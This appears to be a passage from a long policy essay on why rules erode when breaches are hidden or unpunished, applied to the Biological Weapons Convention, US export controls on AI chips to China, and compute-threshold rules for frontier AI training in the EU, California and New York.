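Later work has reduced the estimated size of these effects, but not to zero. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) criticises the design and analysis of the Groningen experiments. Volker (2017) repeated and extended them with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found a smaller absolute effect than originally thought. In Munich, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, also found that disorder leads to more breaches, but only when little is at stake. They suggest that people use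 litter as a quick guide to whether rules are enforced, but think harder about the actual costs and benefits when more is at stake. If so, seeing others break rules should influence a company considering a very profitable offence less than a cyclist deciding whether to drop a flyer, although findings about littering may not extend to corporate offences.

People also tend to be less honest in countries where breaches are common. Researchers gave a die task like Rauhut's to 2,568 students in 23 countries and compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud from at least eight years earlier. Students in countries with few violations claimed on average 0.67 units more than honest reports would have earned them, while those in countries with many claimed 1.03 more. The estimated share of completely honest students ranged from 4% to 87% across countries. But the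 share who lied to get the maximum was unrelated to the index, so the difference was mostly in how many students told smaller lies.

These students were too young to have caused the corruption around them, but poverty or weak institutions could have produced both the corruption and the lying. Measures of national corruption also rely heavily on what people perceive, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breaches from the effect of knowing about them.

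### How a rule can decay in secret

Someone who breaks a rule without anyone noticing can still learn that punishment is less likely than they thought. The University of Cologne's *Criminal offending reduces the perception sanction risks* describes research in which offending lowered young people's estimate of the risk of punishment. Likewise, the Norwegian drivers who drove most had the most realistic idea of how rarely the police catch anyone. Hidden breaches can therefore weaken a rule, one offender at a time, if people obey it mainly because they overestimate the risk of being caught.

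Popitz considered how ignorance of breaches helps keep potential violators compliant, but it can also weaken a rule by misleading inspectors. In the inspection game described earlier, an inspection was worthwhile only if more than 20% of firms violated the rule. An inspector who believes that 10% do so won't inspect, even if the true figure is 30%. Firms that notice this then have less reason to comply.

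Hidden breaches may also cause visible damage. Fishers who find fewer fish each year may suspect one another of overfishing without having seen anyone do it, and Levi would then expect compliance to fall.

*How Institutions Decay*, by Herzog, Hindriks and Wittek, describes how decay can begin inside an organisation without any outside shock. It draws on a psychological theory that people at any moment pursue mainly pleasure, gain or doing the right thing, and that the wish to do right is the most easily displaced. That wish needs constant support from cues such as other people's good conduct. Secrecy can remove this support because it hides compliance as well as breaches. Colleagues who do observe one another may also gradually change their idea of what is normal. The paper's example is NASA, where staff came to accept growing risks before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986.

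Decay of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time. At the more scrupulous of Hindriks's two universities, the honour code and the expected sanctions together outweighed the temptation to cheat by 12 to 10. If the weight of the code fell by 1, there would still be no cheating, so the records would not reveal the decline, but if it fell by 3, everybody would cheat.

Real populations don't usually change all at once, and whether a decline stops depends on how many people respond to each new breach. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do at different levels of compliance by others. They found that 28.5% would obey when hardly anyone else did, and 56% would when almost everyone did, so each one-point drop in others' compliance lowered participants' own by about a third of a point. If news lowered expected compliance by ten points, actual compliance would fall by about 3.4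 points at first, another 1.2 when people learned of that drop, and about five in total, which would weaken a rule like this but not make it collapse.

The farmers sharing a canal were more vulnerable because 65 of the 100 had the same threshold, so one rumour could change how all 65 behaved. A rule is at risk of tipping when many people have thresholds just below the current level of compliance. People who comply whatever others do make tipping less likely. About a fifth of the participants in Gächter's experiment were like this, and Gross and De Dreu found less joint cheating in groups with at least one such person (*Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 2020).

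### A secret programme under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American government made its suspicions public in 1980, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and outsiders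 could not investigate freely. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

While the programme was hidden, the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from making the weapons, but it did force the government to disguise laboratories and invent cover stories, and kept it from openly using the weapons to deter anyone. Its leaders could have withdrawn from the treaty but hid the programme instead, which suggests they expected others to hold them to it. The treaty bound them in the first sense throughout, but had little practical force.

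The treaty's effect on other countries is harder to judge. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s. Neither is known to have resumed production in the 1980s, when American officials suspected Soviet cheating, though the United States did spend more on defences against biological attack. The treaty may have helped by making a return to such weapons politically damaging.

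Secrecy on one side also made it easy to suspect the other. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. Like the people in Rauhut's experiment who thought too badly of the others, he was mistaken, and he had no way to find out because the treaty did not provide for inspections. As a defector, Alibek had reasons to tell such a story, and Soviet leaders had other motives for their programme. But if officials like him really believed it, earlier inspections in the United States might have weakened their case for continuing.

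No member withdrew from the treaty after the Soviet programme was exposed, and dozens more states joined. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol with inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Russia let British and American experts visit some civilian sites but not its military biological laboratories. In the 2020s the US State Department still assessed that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

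This is only a weak test of Popitz's theory. Governments learned of one enormous breach in a treaty with more than a hundred members, not that most members were cheating. Many had little use for biological weapons, so the news didn't tempt them to cheat. Their reaction fits Opp's account better, because they considered the prohibition useful and many responded to the breach by calling for stronger enforcement.

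### When better detection backfires

Detecting more breaches raises the chance of a penalty, but it also reveals how common breaches are, unless the agency keeps the results private. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and the agency detects and punishes 40 of them. New instruments then let it detect 240, but it has the staff to punish only 50. A violator's chance of being detected rises from 13% to 80%, while its chance of being punished rises only from 13% to 17%. If the results are public, everyone can see that 190 known violators went unpunished. If this continues for decades, a court that accepts desuetude might find that the rule has lapsed.

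Detecting more breaches should mainly deter people when officials can punish most of what they find. When American paper mills reduced their violations after another mill was fined, they had learned of the breach and the penalty together. Increasing detection is also safer if people already suspect widespread cheating, or if so much money is at stake that they calculate the risk for themselves.

Publicizing breaches is more likely to do net harm if people have thought well of one another, comply largely because others do, and see little punishment follow. Experiments by Gächter and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In a version of their task where breaking the rule also cost a charity a dollar, a 10% chance of losing all earnings barely changed compliance, which was 62% with the penalty and 61% without it. A 90% chance raised it to 78%. In the separate experiment, seeing six people break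 the rule lowered compliance by 22 points. In such a setting, a small increase in detection that revealed widespread breaches could easily reduce compliance.

If an agency published the penalties but kept the breach rate secret, it would leave exaggerated suspicions uncorrected and deprive legislators of the figure they need to judge whether the law works. A better first step is to ask people how common they think breaches are. If most of them guess too high, publishing the actual rate should help. The wording may also matter. Rauhut cites a study in which households that learned they used less energy than their neighbours began to use more, unless the message praised them for their restraint.

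A regulator could separate the effect of detection from the effect of knowing how common breaches are by randomly assigning districts to four groups: increased detection, publication of the local breach rate, both, or neither. For speeding, road counters that record speeds but not number plates could measure the breaches. If Popitz is right, breaches should rise wherever the published rate is higher than people had guessed, even if detection stays the same. If only deterrence matters, publication should make no difference among people who already know the chance of a penalty. The districts with neither change would show whether compliance declines while breaches stay hidden, and surveys there could show whether the decline begins with people who have already broken the rule without being caught.

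## Chip export controls: what can be seen, and who acts on it

American export controls on AI chips are a current test of these ideas. Few people now deny that smugglers get restricted chips into China. The dispute is over how many chips get through, and whether the main problem is finding the smugglers or acting on what investigators find.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips and sells them to manufacturers that build them into servers. The servers then go to data centres and cloud companies, often through intermediaries abroad.

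The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS announced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out its terms. Unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. They also need a licence for any country if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, the chip used in most smuggling estimates, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to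 get a licence. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

The same rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but it left the text in place for another eighteen months, so the scheme remained legally valid with almost no practical force. The Korea Times reports that the delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Better detection would not have helped, because the government had already told exporters that it would not enforce the scheme.

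### Estimates of the smuggled volume

The most widely used estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes, one through small resellers and one through larger companies that buy in bulk and pass on part of what they buy. It gave each unknown, such as the number of these companies and the size of their orders, a range of plausible values. A computer then drew values from those ranges many times and added up the chips each time, and the spread of these totals is the estimate.

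As a rough check, CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, and more than one seller may list the same chips.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips named in the documents. It also examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported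 $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That sum is not an estimate of smuggling, because the chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia.

The documented purchases and shipments come to about $15 million, while the CNAS median implies billions. Nothing published since has reconciled these figures. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the diversion of chips indisputable but its exact volume unknown.

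### What the prosecutions cover

Three cases account for most of the money in public accusations of chip smuggling:

| Case | Stated value | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | $390 million | Three people charged with fraud over servers that media reports linked to Nvidia chips |
| United States, December 2025 | At least $160 million | A network that exported H100 and H200 chips |
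| United States, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | Three people indicted for conspiring to export servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia |

The Singapore figure comes from CNAS, and the December 2025 figure from a congressional letter released by Rep. Amo's office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* describes a case involving servers made by the American company Super Micro as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. One of the accused is a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board. Court records also contain allegations that people involved deceived auditors and officials conducting an inspection. If so, passing some of those checks was not evidence of compliance.

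CNAS mentions a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the estimated 140,000 smuggled chips would be worth $7 billion, and the two American cases, which total $2.66 billion, would equal 38% of that. If the true number was 300,000 chips, the share would be 18%. If it was 10,000, the year's smuggling was worth only $500 million, less than a fifth of what prosecutors allege in the two cases, so either the low end of the range is too low or most of the alleged exports happened in other years.

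The 38% figure is a share of the trade's value, not a smuggler's chance of being caught. The cases may span several years, while the estimate covers one. The figure also depends almost entirely on a single indictment, without which it would be about 2%. Even with correct totals, the share of value can differ from the share of smugglers caught. If a hundred groups smuggle chips and prosecutors charge two of them, one of which handled a third of the trade, a group's average chance of being charged is 2%, although the two cases cover more than a third of the chips.

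The numerator and the denominator also aren't independent, because CNAS extrapolated from known cases. Prosecution is the last step in a process that starts with detection, so investigators may know of smugglers whom nobody has charged, and charges for 2024 shipments may still be years away.

A smuggler would weigh the risk of punishment against the profit. BIS can fine a violator twice the value of an unlawful transaction, or about $374,000, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. If a smuggler's profit is 30% of the sale price, then by Becker's formula, a fine of twice the sale's value deters the sale only when the chance of paying it is above 15%. An intermediary with few assets couldn't pay it. The accused in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years in prison if convicted, but that threat is weaker for people whom American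 courts can't reach. David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, has said that the financial penalties are too low to deter.

### The inspectors

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. His enforcement unit had $122 million for fiscal 2026, with 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. The administration asked for $301 million for 2027, enough for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. The unit handles every controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported chip deals, more than twice the agency's yearly enforcement budget at the time, which it put at $55 million.

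In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all after the goods had shipped. For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks in fiscal 2024 against 1,786,369 exports, or about one for every 10,000. This ratio is not the detection rate for AI chips, because the exports include all kinds of goods and BIS picks shipments that look risky. Chips bound for China through Malaysia would count as exports to Malaysia, not China, so inspectors would have to look for them there.

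BIS also has problems choosing which shipments to target. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns the controls on Russia and Belarus, found that specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and with spreadsheets. One looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not mention using the agency's guidelines on which shipments to target, and one was not familiar with them. BIS had opened 290 cases relating to the two countries and closed seven. Cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close.

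The China audit found failures unrelated to how hard breaches are to detect. Of 642 checks approved between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in the agency's system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the agency's watch list. Managers learned of these failures only from the auditors, partly because the software doesn't have alerts for overdue checks. BIS accepted the recommendations and has since followed up on those 13 companies.

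### Failing to detect and failing to act

Failing to follow up an unsatisfactory check is probably neglect, but former officials now allege that leaders of the Commerce Department impeded investigations. In November, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported their claims that the department under Secretary Howard Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) followed on 3 December. According to the passages in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly halted in 2025, and investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

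Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The agency's annual report also describes enforcement as far stronger in 2025 than in 2024. Total penalties rose from about $16 million to $324 million, and indictments rose from 112 to 162.

Those totals don't show whether the allegation is true. Of the $108 million in administrative penalties, $95 million came from one company, Cadence, which had exported chip-design software and hardware. The convictions listed in the report include those of people who trafficked heroin, sold guns without a licence or smuggled stolen cars. The Super Micro indictment is better evidence for the department, because BIS jointly led the investigation that produced it. But one large case can go ahead while dozens of others stall. The Senate Banking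 Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, so he may soon testify under oath.

Other inaction is easier to document. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies it considers a risk, and exporters generally need a licence to supply them. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added no entries since October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. She also cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. Better detection can't fix that, since officials already had the names.

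The most helpful remedy depends on whether the main problem is detecting violations or acting on them. If investigators detect 10% of smuggling operations and the department lets one in ten of those cases proceed to a penalty, doubling detection raises the chance of a penalty from 1% to 2%, while letting nine in ten cases proceed raises it to 9%. The investigators reportedly went to the FBI, which is one way to get the rules enforced when the department doesn't act, but the FBI belongs to the same administration.

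### What Nvidia can know about its customers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on the day the second CBS report appeared. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he acknowledged the smuggling of computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after manufacturers had built the chips into servers. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. Knowing the end users was a real problem, he said, "because obviously they're not my customers". A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

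Huang had sounded more confident in an earlier remark, quoted by the Reuters reporter Nellis, that the companies Nvidia sells to "monitor themselves very carefully". Senators Warren and Banks wrote that press reports available at the time contradicted this.

Buyers and sellers are poor monitors of one another because both profit from the sale. Unlike an employer declaring wages, a server maker gains nothing by reporting a good customer. The new data-centre rule applies only to exporters who have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which gives them some reason not to ask, although the authorities can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. CNAS proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, so that employees would gain by reporting violations even though their companies would not.

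### Checking where a chip is

Another proposal is to use the chips themselves to verify their location. In the version that CSET considers most robust, a landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends a message over the internet to a chip and measures the time until it receives a reply that only that chip could have produced.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has had to make the journey in both directions, so the chip can be no further away than

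200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

and it is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not in China, since even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is well over 1,500 kilometres away. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond and a half to show the same thing.

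A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, in storage or broken. Slow replies and silence therefore give inspectors leads to follow up, but they don't prove smuggling.

CSET recommends combining such a system with physical inspections for this reason. Under its proposal, one body would track where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET thinks the cost would be feasible but not trivial, and that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns of serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. One limit is that the method shows where a chip is but not who is using it, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass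 even if a Chinese company were renting it from abroad.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia had already developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that not every customer or country would necessarily accept it. A voluntary system will miss the most important cases if the buyers involved in smuggling are the ones who refuse it.

### The Chip Security Act

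The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, though only "to the maximum extent practicable".

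Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, companies' own statements, and location signals as the draft's options for the mechanism. The department would choose among them, so the mechanism need not involve signals. If the department settled for companies' statements, the Act would add little to the self-monitoring that has already failed.

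Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. Her objection is fair, because American polluters took advantage of a monitoring schedule they knew in advance, and servers are easier to move than a factory. She also thinks a year is too long to wait.

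Industry has the opposite complaint. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, replies that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But Huang's testimony about Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. The objection that the requirements are untested is stronger, because nobody has shown how such a system performs against determined smugglers. CSET's proposal to let companies try different methods before BIS prescribes one is a reasonable answer to that objection.

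The Act is not yet law. Members of Congress are negotiating over whether to include it and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the Act passes, it would mainly improve detection, and officials would still have to pursue the leads.

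### Do the controls change what people do?

The controls clearly change the conduct of companies that sell under their own names. Nvidia stopped selling its best chips to China and instead sold the H20, a weaker chip that the rules then allowed. When the government restricted the H20 too, in April 2025, Nvidia faced a charge of $5.5 billion, a rough indication of how large the lawful trade had been. The controls also had an effect that regulators did not want, as Chinese companies seeking better chips began renting them in other countries.

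Prices show how much the controls cost Chinese buyers. CNAS describes a smuggled order priced at $50,000 per H100. Lawful buyers elsewhere commonly paid roughly $25,000 to $40,000 at the time, depending on what equipment came with the chip, so the smuggled chips carried a premium of roughly 25% to 100%. That is a substantial expense, but a well-funded AI company can afford it. CNAS also cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Rents depend on local demand and on chips that arrived before the ban, so they are weaker evidence of the cost of smuggling, but they don't suggest a desperate shortage.

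There is less evidence about delays. Several Chinese resellers and start-ups told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get. The universities in the C4ADS study got theirs in small numbers, inside larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. Small numbers may be enough for research, but leading developers train models on tens of thousands of chips. Lawful exporters face a delay that smugglers avoid. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, compared with 38 in 2023.

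The most important measure is how much computing power China has compared with what it would have had without the controls. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the capacity for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For running finished models, the range was 1% to 30%, with a median of 6%. At the median, perfect enforcement would have cut China's new training capacity that year by a tenth. The rest of that capacity came from Chinese-designed chips and from Nvidia chips that were legal to export.

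The effect of the controls themselves also depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. If they would have bought 500,000 H100s in 2024 and smugglers brought in 140,000, the controls kept out 360,000, or 72%, before counting the weaker chips that companies bought instead. If they would have bought only 200,000, the controls kept out 30%. Demand was probably closer to the higher figure or above it. Of 22 notable models that Chinese developers had trained by 2025 and whose hardware was known, only two used Chinese chips, and Chinese companies spent billions on the H20 even though it was worse than the H100.

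The controls therefore bind in the second sense, even though smugglers may move hundreds of thousands of chips a year. They bind mainly because a few large companies are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. They constrain intermediaries much less, since intermediaries can charge a premium and few have been prosecuted.

Changes in the law will make this harder to measure. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, hours after the Justice Department announced its case against a network smuggling H200s and other chips. Senators protested the decision in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Buyers who can get a chip legally have less reason to pay a smuggler for it, so a fall in H200 smuggling would not show that enforcement had improved. The price of chips that are still banned is a better guide. If the licence requirement for the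 five new countries works, that price should rise in China relative to elsewhere.

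## Rules on training runs: what regulators and auditors can see

Export controls govern where AI chips go, but an inspector who finds a chip in a lawful data centre can't tell from its location whether it is training a model, running a finished one or forecasting the weather. Some governments now regulate training as well. The main duties they place on developers apply above a compute threshold, so an authority has to know roughly how much computation a developer has used before it can tell whether those duties apply.

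### Three laws and their thresholds

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and lighter duties apply from roughly 10²³ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold, so notice may be due before training starts. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep documentation that states how much computation the training used. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

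The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says its evaluators can examine source code, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says it can fine a company just for refusing an information request. But in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials say they prefer to start with technical "compliance dialogues". This approach, with fines held in reserve, is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended for treaties.

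The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the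 legislature also dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General make rules.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, or pay $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. The office has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it could demand more information later.

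| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ for systemic risk | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice of a training run | Within two weeks | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
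| Special power to demand information | Documents, model access, source code | None | Further reports, if the new office makes rules requiring them |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No federal statute requires developers to report training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order told them to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

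In California and New York, a developer can legally start an enormous training run without telling anyone. California requires a release report only when the developer makes the model available to others, and the report must cover things like supported languages and intended uses but not the amount of computation. A developer that kept its model in-house could still break the law by publishing no framework or withholding its summaries of internal risks. To enforce those requirements, though, the state would have to find out about a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

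The penalties in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, those duties are norms rather than rules, because they lack an "or else".

The American penalties are small, even for large developers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate that training a frontier model costs around $100 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 1% of that. If staying silent is worth more than $1 million to a developer, a single penalty won't deter it even when detection is certain. The European maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. By Becker's formula, a 1% chance of paying that would deter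 any breach worth less than €6 million.

### How an authority would learn of an unreported run

All three laws rely mainly on what developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this approach as long as government bodies can check the companies' claims, because the companies hold much of the expertise. Checking is the weak part of the approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. However, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Attorney General announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

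Outsiders can sometimes work out the size of a run themselves. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Meta disclosed that its largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took about

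6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

operations. That is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Many developers publish neither number, and analysts then have to guess from the number of chips, the length of the run and how efficiently the chips worked. If such an estimate can be wrong by a factor of three either way, a run put at 6 × 10²⁵ could be anything from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶. A European official could be confident that the developer should have notified the Commission, but a Californian one couldn't tell whether SB 53 applied. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the law soon after it passed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶, including ones from OpenAI and xAI. Analysts also can't estimate the size of a run they have never heard of.

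An employee might reveal an undeclared training run. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility, including one that removed contractors. The engineer who schedules jobs on the computers is the person most likely to notice an undeclared run, but may well not qualify for protection.

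Employees who report breaches still have some legal protection. SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The main gap is in protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, and it is legal to start a large training run without telling the state. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on that state's general labour law. In the EU, the directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law has covered the AI Act since August 2026.

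Requests for documents help once an authority has a reason to make them. The Commission can demand a developer's documentation, including the figure for training compute, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to models that may pose systemic risk. California's Attorney General has general subpoena powers, but SB 53 adds no new ones and doesn't require anyone to keep a record of training compute. It does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

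### What has come to light so far

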